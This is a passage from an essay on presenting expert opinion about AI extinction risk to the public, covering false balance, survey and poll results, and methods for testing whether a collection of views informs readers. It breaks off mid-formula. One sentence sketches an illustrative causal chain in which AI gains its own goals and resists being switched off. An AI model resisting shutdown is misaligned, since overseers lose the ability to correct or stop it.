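| Format | What it does well | How it can mislead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for each side | Shows the arguments in little space | Makes a small minority look large | Koehler's experiments show the distortion |
| Space in proportion to numbers | Lets readers see the split as they read | Can remove a small minority altogether | Koehler proposes it but did not test it |
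| Chart or table of all the answers | Shows the size of each group | Gives no reasons, and depends on how the compiler groups the answers | Koehler's participants judged agreement best from a table alone |
| Agreed points before disputed ones | Shows that a dispute is limited | Can hide a dispute behind vague agreement | None of these studies tested it |

Proportional space works best when the split is moderate. A compiler with ten quotations could give seven to a 70 percent majority and three to the minority. But for the carbon tax panel, a compiler would need 50 quotations to include one economist who disagreed and keep the proportions right. With ten, the compiler could honestly either leave the dissenters out or include one and say how few there are. Proportional quotation also draws a compiler's attention away from the quality of the arguments, which doesn't depend on how many people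 hold them.

Choosing typical experts instead of extreme ones can also help. In two versions of the film experiment, some participants read two excerpts from middling reviews. They distinguished good films from divisive ones about as well as people who saw only the table. But when Koehler asked about the reviews in general, they perceived more agreement among the critics than the table-only group did. Quoting two moderate AI researchers could likewise make the field look more united than it is.

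A chart or table shows the split most accurately, but how divided the experts look depends on how the compiler groups their answers. If a chart of extinction estimates groups the AI Impacts answers as "1 percent or less", "more than 1 but less than 10", "10 to less than 25" and "25 or more", the four bars are almost equal, and the researchers look evenly divided. If the chart has only two groups, split at 25 percent, the bar for the lower estimates is about three times as tall as the other. Narrow groups of equal width avoid most of this distortion but take more room.

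Numbers may also influence readers less than quotations do unless a picture accompanies them. Koehler cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues on false balance about vaccines and autism. A figure for the scientific majority offset the false balance more when it appeared with a photograph of a scientist or a group of scientists. A row of 20 small icons of people, with 15 shaded, might do the same for a 75 percent majority of AI researchers. The vaccine experiment measured people's own beliefs, though, so the photographs may have made the majority more persuasive without making readers' estimates of its size more accurate.

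There is good reason to start with the points experts agree on, though this hasn't been tested directly. It could limit the loss of credibility and the wider doubt that conflicting claims can cause. In Koehler's economics experiment, people who read the agreeing economist first were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion, which is a small hint that order matters. But this happened for disputed claims as well as widely accepted ones, so order can also make agreement look more useful than it is.

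The agreed points have to be specific enough for someone to reject. "AI could have serious effects" would get nearly everyone's support, and a reader could take it as support for either side. Each point also needs its own count, because a compiler who writes "experts agree" may mean 60 percent or 97. With Field's survey, a short entry could read:

Of 111 people with experience in machine learning, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. They were divided on whether those risks are overstated, with 43 percent agreeing that they are. About one in ten of those invited took part.

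Two or three quotations from each group can follow, with the group's size beside them. Koehler's results suggest that readers will still give the smaller group somewhat too much weight, so the counts should appear next to the quotations as well as at the top.

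## What happens when people are shown experts' views on AI risk

Most experiments on conflict, consensus and false balance are about climate science, medicine or economics. In a smaller group of studies, researchers showed people warnings about AI and recorded how their views changed. The warnings shifted people's estimates of the danger, usually modestly. But few of these studies included a dissenting expert's view, and several had no comparison group.

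### Before and after one article or video

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions before and after reading or watching one media item about AI and human extinction.

Georgiadis used two measures. For the first, participants ranked events that might cause human extinction in the next century, and she counted an item as effective for a participant who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Items were effective for between 26 and 64 percent of participants, with an average of 40 percent. For the second, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and their mean estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

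The first measure is weak. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. The measure also includes only rises in participants' answers. If, for no particular reason, 20 percent of participants gave a higher answer the second time and 20 percent gave a lower one, the measure would still indicate that the video had raised awareness in 20 percent of viewers.

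The change in the mean is more informative, because random rises and falls cancel out. But everyone who answered the questions twice saw a media item in between, so the surveys can't show how much of the 6.8-point rise came from people guessing what the researcher hoped to find. Georgiadis also did not test whether the change lasted. She mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of this rise persisted, the mean would have settled at about 17 percent.

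That would be close to the mean of 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave AI Impacts that year when asked a broader question. So the participants may have started slightly below the researchers' mean and finished slightly above it. They could have done so without learning anything about researchers' views, which Georgiadis did not ask them to estimate.

A later pilot study has similar limits. Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI risk, had people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. He reports that 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56 percent moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are likely to report more concern right after reading an article that argues for it, and the percentages don't show how many would still feel that way a week later.

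### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by far the largest of these studies, which ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were Americans, and those in the second were half Americans and half Britons.

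Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks and the third's were about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

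The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the existential headlines than among people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still appear to be confirmed by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

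| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
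| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of its range. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study the existential headlines slightly increased it.

In the second study, however, people who read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, though this narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study, which was larger, found a small rise. Its published P value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, which would matter little even if it were real.

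The experiments therefore give good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individual readers complacent about present harms. They are less useful for judging whether newspapers and legislators get distracted, because a reader can rate every danger as serious, but a legislator who spends time on extinction has less time for problems such as biased hiring software.

Participants in all groups of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Americans showed the same pattern in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll after the warnings of September 2026. According to The Pulse of NH, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

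Each of the three groups that read headlines saw only one kind of message. No participant saw one expert warn of extinction and another reject the warning, so the experiments can't show whether a dissenting view would have reduced the effect.

### Which warnings make people want to act

People can come to believe that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

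Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score and ranked last or second last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper's stated aim is to find messages that will mobilise people to demand AI regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they also argue that such messages are bound to fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test supports the ranking but doesn't show which of these explanations,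 if any, is right.

The method also ranks some theme last, whether respondents find all 18 messages compelling or would not sign a petition for any of them. The scores therefore don't measure how many people an extinction message would persuade. They also depend on which three messages represent a theme. One poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that respondents chose its other messages as best and worst about equally often.

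Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that, for messages about jobs and children, describing a concrete risk worked better than appealing to consensus. A collection of expert opinion may therefore move readers more by explaining what worries experts than by reporting how many are worried. This fits the small effect of consensus messages on support for climate policy. However, the study tested campaign slogans, and a compiler who only wants to inform readers does not need to rouse them.

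The test also took place in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face the following summer. In sessions Engagious ran in August 2026, participants found catastrophic risks more persuasive once the script described the attack. It may have made a danger that seemed abstract in 2025 easier to picture.

In mid-2026, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction still did not name it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So only about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely (2 out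 of 27, with some rounding error) named AI as a top issue. That is hardly more than the share among all voters, so expecting extinction evidently made little difference to what voters cared about most.

This may be because some voters call extinction "likely" to express general dislike of AI, or because others believe it but think voting can't prevent it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, gives some support to the second explanation. In the study, 1,200 Americans saw messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and the credibility of the message had the most effect on how large people judged the risk to be. Conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for increasing support for regulation.

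### Audiences that heard objections

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience had about 13 minutes for questions.

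About 180 people attended the public event, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote themselves, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges, "40–60%" and "60–80%", so a few changed answers could have moved the median from one to the other. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of attendees chose the same range both times.

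Familiarity with the subject made a large difference. After the event, attendees reported how much they had heard about the arguments for existential risk beforehand. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Same range | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
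| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterwards, the least familiar gave the highest estimates. This could be because people were responding to arguments that were new to them, since newcomers had the most to learn. It could also be because newcomers were less able to spot the weak points in a good speaker's case.

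Only ten people called themselves experts, and only two of them changed their answers. If experts had the same 22 percent chance of moving up as people who had heard a great deal, the chance that none of the ten would do so is

0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

The experts may have reacted no differently from other well-read attendees. If they had reacted at the newcomers' rate of 60 percent, the chance of their result would be about 1 in 10,000. The event probably had more effect on people who were new to the arguments, but the results from these ten people don't show whether it made experts more sceptical.

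The event had no comparison group, and people had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. The surveys were anonymous, but attendees may still have felt some pressure to show that they had been listening. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems. They were also the event's moderator and speaker, so they had an interest in its success.

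Attendees also became more confident in their estimates. Their average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and newcomers gained 0.80 points. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but newcomers had spent an hour listening to one expert answer objections. If they had also learned that AI researchers' estimates run from 0 to 100 percent, some of them should arguably have become less confident. The surveys had no question about what attendees thought other experts believed, so they can't show whether attendees learned how widely experts disagree.

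The objections Kestin read out gave the audience some of the exchange between opponents that Goldman considers useful to a novice. But Kestin was moderating and didn't have to defend other people's objections, so Soares could answer each one without a committed opponent to reply.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark in a vote before the debate, and a somewhat smaller majority did so afterwards. The sceptics gained a few points, so they won under the debate's rules.

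At Harvard, where one expert presented the case, the average estimate went up. In Toronto, with two experts on each side, support for the worried side went slightly down. These results don't show whether the sceptics' presence made the difference, because the two audiences heard different speakers, almost three years apart, and answered different questions. Many people can also change their minds without changing the totals much. If 12 percent of an audience left the worried side and 9 percent joined it, support for that side would fall by only 3 points, although 21 percent of the audience had changed their minds.

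### None of these studies tested a collection

The table compares the main studies by what people saw and whether it included dissent.

| Study | What people saw | Comparison group | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | None | Only if the item happened to contain it |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with one message | People who saw other headlines or none | None |
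| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short campaign messages | None; respondents compared messages | None |
| Harvard event | One speaker and a moderator | None | Objections from the moderator and audience |
| Munk Debate | Two speakers on each side | None | Half the speakers |

Only the two live events were designed to include dissenting views, and neither had a comparison group. None of the five used a collection of expert opinion, and the smaller studies don't test one either. Katja Grace (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, describes an informal survey she ran with Nathan Young on how Americans felt about various arguments for AI risk. It tested the arguments one at a time, without the range of expert opinion that a collection would include.

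None of these researchers gave lay readers an anthology or a full survey report and measured what they learned. Someone else may have done so, but the studies usually cited on how the public responds to warnings about AI don't show how readers would respond to a book with ten worried experts and ten unworried ones. Experiments on false balance suggest that readers would overestimate how evenly experts are divided if the true split were lopsided. We can only guess whether they would also become more worried about AI, less worried or just more confused.

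### Lay people and experts compared

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of lay people and experts, using surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the summer and autumn of 2024. The two groups would give similar answers if lay people simply adopted experts' views.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
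| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

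The public was far more worried than the experts overall, but the two groups were almost equally concerned about false information and bias, and they had similar doubts about AI companies. They differed most about people's own lives and work.

Some of these gaps don't involve disagreement about facts. An AI researcher who expects to benefit from AI and a truck driver who expects it to harm him may both be right. If the driver learned that 76 percent of experts expected to gain, he would have no reason to expect the same for himself.

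Pew didn't ask lay people what they thought experts believed. They may have known that most experts were optimistic and disagreed with them, or they may have assumed that experts were as worried as they were. Someone who learned about expert opinion from lists of alarmed researchers in the news could easily assume the latter. They would be following the experts they had read about, but their view would be far from that of most experts.

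A few polls offer indirect evidence of how expert views affect readers. In late 2024, 36 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The figure was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. People who consider themselves well informed may have read more warnings, or worried people may read more about AI. By contrast, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people who used AI a lot worried about it less in a Chapman University survey. Using AI and reading about it may affect people differently, though neither poll can show cause and effect.

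The comparison between experts and the public also depends on which experts Pew counted. Sixty percent of experts at universities and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies.

### Public opinion after the warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning and the reactions to it reached millions of people in September 2026. If experts' warnings have a large effect on the public, polls taken afterwards might be expected to show it.

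A Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Yet 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. People may have paid more attention to other experts, or taken the leaders' admission of danger as another reason to distrust them.

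When asked to choose, 52 percent of respondents said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published another poll in October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

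These figures show that the public was worried, but only earlier polls can show whether worry had grown. Several organisations had asked the same question repeatedly.

| Poll | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
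| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

In the Quinnipiac series, opinion of AI became more negative well before September. The share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, then hardly changed over the next six months, which included Coxon's resignation. Gallup (2026) also found more pessimism than the year before, but the increase only returned it to its 2023 level.

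Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has barely grown since. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) dates those surveys to December 2022 and the first week of August 2023. The Center for AI Safety published its statement between them, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months. Many more warnings followed over the next three years, and concern stayed within two points of 52 percent.

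Answers to questions about extinction have changed more. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults found 46 percent concerned that AI would end the human race, ten points more than in late 2024. A later YouGov report found that concern had risen again since March 2025. Prominent researchers were warning of extinction throughout, so their warnings alone can't easily explain why concern fell and then rose.

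The September warnings may have had an effect even though Quinnipiac's figure stayed flat. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September poll had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of almost 7 points to a rise of almost 3. The question was also about people's daily lives, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction while still expecting AI to help with everyday tasks such as email. Quinnipiac's March release gave no figure for human survival to compare with the 73 percent.

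Other pollsters did see concern rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

#### Why the polls can't isolate the warnings

Suppose a pollster had asked about human survival in both March and September and found that concern had risen by 10 points. The rise would still combine several effects:

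change in concern = effect of experts' warnings + effect of AI incidents + effect of everything else.

The pollster would know only the total change. The warnings could account for all 10 points, or for none of them if the attack on Hugging Face had frightened people by itself. The warnings could even have reassured people slightly while the incidents alarmed them.

The two effects are hard to separate. The reports on the July attack appeared less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and news stories often covered the attack and the warnings together. A reader may have believed the warnings because of the attack, or paid attention to the attack because experts had explained what it meant. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which combines the warnings with the attack.

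Americans were also arguing about data centres, jobs and President Trump's opposition to regulation, and elections were approaching. Marketplace reports that the Chapman survey collected its data in the spring, before local opposition to data centres hardened. Two fears about AI already ranked third and seventh among all those it measured, ahead of climate change, but they concerned harm to politics and the economy. These worries could raise the share of people who say AI is developing too fast even if no expert had mentioned extinction.

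Measuring how reading experts' views affects people requires an experiment that decides at random who sees those views. Worried people are more likely to click on stories about experts' warnings, so comparing people who had read the warnings with people who hadn't would not separate the effect of reading them from the worry that led people to read them.

Recent experts have had little influence on some people's views of AI risk. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. To explain the danger that AI could kill people, he mentioned *Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. A poll would count his answer alongside that of someone who had read all of Coxon's thread.

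## Testing whether a collection informs or confuses

A compiler can choose experts carefully, report their numbers correctly and still leave readers with the wrong idea. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, point out that nobody can know how well a message works without checking how people interpret it. Interviews with about a dozen readers will reveal many of the misunderstandings. A randomised comparison needs hundreds of readers, but it can show whether the collection itself affected what readers think, and it works just as well on a collection already in print.

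### Mapping what experts and readers think

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how something works a mental model. In the 1990s, M. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way of writing about risks in which the writer compares experts' mental models with lay people's and tries to fill the gaps.

Researchers start with the experts and draw an influence diagram, in which arrows connect each factor to the ones it affects. *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) advises completing most of the diagram before planning any interviews with the public, because the diagram determines which topics the interviews should cover.

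AI experts would disagree about the diagram. One chain of arrows might run from AI that outperforms people, to AI that has its own goals, to AI that resists being switched off, to a permanent loss of human control. Some experts would reject the second arrow and others the third, so a compiler should note beside each arrow how many accept it. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, recommend consulting experts with opposing views when a subject is contested. They also recommend confidentiality, so that experts can depart from the norms of their field.

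The map should also cover what Goldman calls secondary questions, such as how far apart the experts' estimates are and which outcome they refer to, because a compiler can grade readers' answers to these.

The next step is to interview readers, starting with a broad prompt. Bostrom's interviews on climate change began with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change". A compiler could open with "Tell me what you've heard about what experts think of the dangers of AI", then follow up on whatever the person mentions, using that person's own words and not correcting mistakes.

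An interviewer who mentions extinction too early may suggest the idea to people. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to list the three most likely causes of human extinction, and estimated from their answers that 9 percent of the public would name AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 17 percent picked AI from a list. Lists don't raise every answer, since 58 percent named climate change unprompted and only 38 percent chose it from the list. Fewer people may name AI unprompted because they don't think of it or because they worry that it sounds silly.

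Each interview takes 30 to 90 minutes. According to Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 10 to 15 are usually enough, because further interviews produce hardly any new ideas. A sample this small can't show how common a belief is, so a follow-up survey is needed to measure that. In the climate interviews, some people thought that recycling and other environmentally friendly habits would help limit climate change. The researchers probably wouldn't have thought to ask about this, but after hearing it they added it to a survey, which confirmed the confusion in a larger sample.

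Participants in a survey described in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) named a wide variety of risks to society, although earlier work had suggested that many people knew of only a few. The survey used scenarios of AI failures, which eight experts checked to establish what each one illustrated. It also suggested that people can be good at using AI tools without knowing about potentially harmful ways companies develop them.

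### Drafting, and listening to people read

Interviews usually reveal more gaps than a short text can fill. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, another chapter of their book, Morgan and colleagues recommend concentrating on the facts that would make the most difference to the most readers. Suppose that 80 percent of readers don't know that a survey's "extinction" figure also covers disempowerment, and that learning this would change how 10 percent of them see expert opinion. Suppose also that 40 percent of readers don't know how widely the estimates vary, and that learning this would change the views of half of them. The first fact would help 8 percent of all readers and the second 20 percent, so the text should give priority to the variation in estimates, even though fewer readers are unaware of it.

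*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes a medical version of this exercise. Jon Merz modelled patients' decisions about surgery on the neck arteries and found that only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to the choice. Doctors shouldn't hide the others, but they should first make sure patients understand those few.

The compiler then asks some readers to read the draft aloud and say what they think as they go. One might stop at the word "median", or take "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" to mean that a tenth of humanity will die. Think-aloud sessions can also show that readers don't think a text describes them. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite research on heatwave warnings in which people over 70 objected to being called old and didn't consider themselves vulnerable.

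They recommend writing for a reading age of about 11, which can help people understand a text without making them think less of it. The quoted experts should check the simplified version, since a simpler word may change the meaning of a claim. Their corrections may then need to be tested with readers again.

A short quiz can follow. In *Evaluating Risk Communications* (1994), Bostrom, Atman and colleagues compared three brochures about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, using think-aloud sessions, problems to solve and a true-false test. The test also let people answer "maybe true", "don't know" or "maybe false". These extra answers matter for a collection on AI because they help distinguish readers who don't know how far experts agree, and need information, from readers who are certain that all experts agree, and also need a reason to doubt that belief.

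### What the method has achieved

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* reviews the evidence up to early 2014. Over 100 papers had used the approach, but only 12 wrote a risk communication and tested it. All 12 reported an improvement on at least one measure, usually knowledge. Eight had a comparison group, and only five reported assigning people at random.

The results are encouraging, but the researchers usually wrote both the text and the quiz. A quiz on facts that appear in only one brochure will favour that brochure. In a trial of a video for young women about sexually transmitted disease, Downs and colleagues gave some of the comparison group a book with the same information, and the video did not increase knowledge significantly more. The video did seem to affect behaviour, since women in the comparison group were twice as likely to be diagnosed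 with a disease. A compiler can reduce the bias by asking someone who hasn't seen the draft to write the quiz from the experts' map.

### Four groups of readers

For the randomised comparison, a computer assigns each participant to one of four groups:

- one reads an article of similar length that has nothing to do with AI;
- one reads a single expert's view;
- one reads the collection;
- one reads the collection with an explanation of why the experts disagree.

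An unrelated article is better than a blank page because people who receive nothing are more likely to drop out. In the single-expert group, different people should read different experts from the collection, or the result will depend on whether the compiler happened to pick an alarmed one. The explanation makes the fourth version longer than the third, so adding neutral material to the third, such as fuller biographies, helps ensure that any difference comes from the explanation and not from extra reading time.

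The table gives possible questions for a collection that reports AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which 51 percent of respondents put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

| Outcome | Question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the split | "In the survey you read about, what share of researchers said 10 percent or more?" | Correct if within 10 points of 51; only for people who saw the figure |
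| Error in perceived consensus | "Out of every 100 AI researchers, how many would say 10 percent or more?" | Distance from 51 in either direction |
| Own estimate | "How likely do you think this outcome is?" | No right answer |
| Confidence | "How sure are you of your estimate?" | No right answer |
| Trust | Ratings of the experts' competence, honesty and concern for others | No right answer, but a fall across all experts is a warning |
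| Dismissal | Agreement with "Experts know nothing about this" | More agreement suggests confusion |

The compiler should calculate each reader's error before averaging. If half of the readers guess 20 and half guess 80, the average guess of 50 looks almost perfect, but the average reader is wrong by 30 points. The compiler should also give small errors little weight. Most of the invited researchers did not answer the survey, so a reader who guesses 40 because he suspects worried researchers were more eager to reply has understood the survey rather well.

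Confidence can reasonably go down when readers learn how widely the experts' estimates vary.

The last item in the table tests for a reaction that Fischhoff describes. People who have heard only confident experts may take an honest statement of uncertainty for evasiveness, or conclude that scientists are completely confused and that one guess is as good as another. He thought this had happened with climate change, where some people heard the debate as "anything goes" even though the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably. Adding a second statement, "Nobody can give a precise probability for this", helps separate that reaction from a sensible one. Readers who agree with this statement but reject the last item in the table have understood Hinton's remark about wild guesses.

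If readers' estimates of expert consensus become more accurate and their dismissal of the experts stays the same, the collection has informed them. If their estimates become more accurate but dismissal rises, they have learned how the experts are split and used the split as a reason to ignore them. The compiler should decide before the test how much extra dismissal would justify rewriting the text.

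### Why a change in worry doesn't measure understanding

Someone who thought no scientist took extinction seriously may become more worried after reading a good collection, and someone who thought all scientists expected it may become less worried. With equal numbers of each, average worry won't change, although every reader now has a more accurate picture.

*Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) shows that less worry can be the right result. New York State had measured radon in about 2,300 homes, and owners received their readings with one of several brochures about the risk. Most readings were low, and owners' average rating of the danger from radon fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale. But their rating of the danger from hazardous waste also fell, by 16 percent, although they had received no new information about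 it, so worry about a risk can change even when people have learned nothing about it.

No brochure did best on every measure. Owners who received descriptions and were encouraged to judge for themselves improved most on a quiz. The numerical brochures brought people's sense of their own risk closer to the measured risk. Johnson and Fisher conclude that communicators must first decide what they want people to be able to do, and warn that simply reducing anxiety may not educate anyone.

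The radon researchers could compare each homeowner's fear with the radon level measured in the living room. There is no comparable measurement for AI risk, so someone compiling expert opinions can test whether readers know what the experts think, but not whether they are worried enough.

### What tests of medical decision aids found

Doctors use decision aids, such as leaflets and videos, to help patients with choices that have no single right answer. Like a collection of expert opinion, these aids have to explain uncertain risks without pushing the reader toward one side. Researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than any text about AI.

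A 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled 209 randomised trials of decision aids, with over 107,000 participants. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, the aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people 1.94 times as likely to judge their risk accurately. The review found no evidence that they increased anxiety or regret. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* reports a similar ratio for risk perception, 2.27, but it pooled only four studies and the true figure could be from 1.27 to 4.06.

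People can become better informed without changing what they choose. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* combines earlier reviews and finds that decision aids multiplied the odds of knowing about cancer risks and the benefits of screening by 3.36. For example, that would raise 50 percent correct to 77 percent. The aids had no significant effect on whether people went for screening. The studies varied a good deal, so these averages are rough, but they support measuring knowledge and persuasion separately.

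*Quantity over quality* describes a British trial whose simple design makes it a convenient model. In the trial, 163 women waiting for an abortion consultation received a three-page guide to the available methods, and 165 received a leaflet about contraception. Afterwards, the first group knew more about the methods than the second and was no more anxious. Budescu's work on the IPCC's probability phrases is the closest model for testing wording.

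These results are probably the best that can be expected from a collection on AI, because a patient with a decision to make next week has a strong reason to concentrate, and the risks in a medical leaflet usually come from records of earlier patients.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose that 55 percent of people who read the plain collection can pick the right description of how researchers are divided, and the compiler hopes that an explanation will raise this to 65 percent. The number of people needed in each group is

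n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.55, p₂ is 0.65 and p is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so that an explanation with no effect would appear to have one only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is

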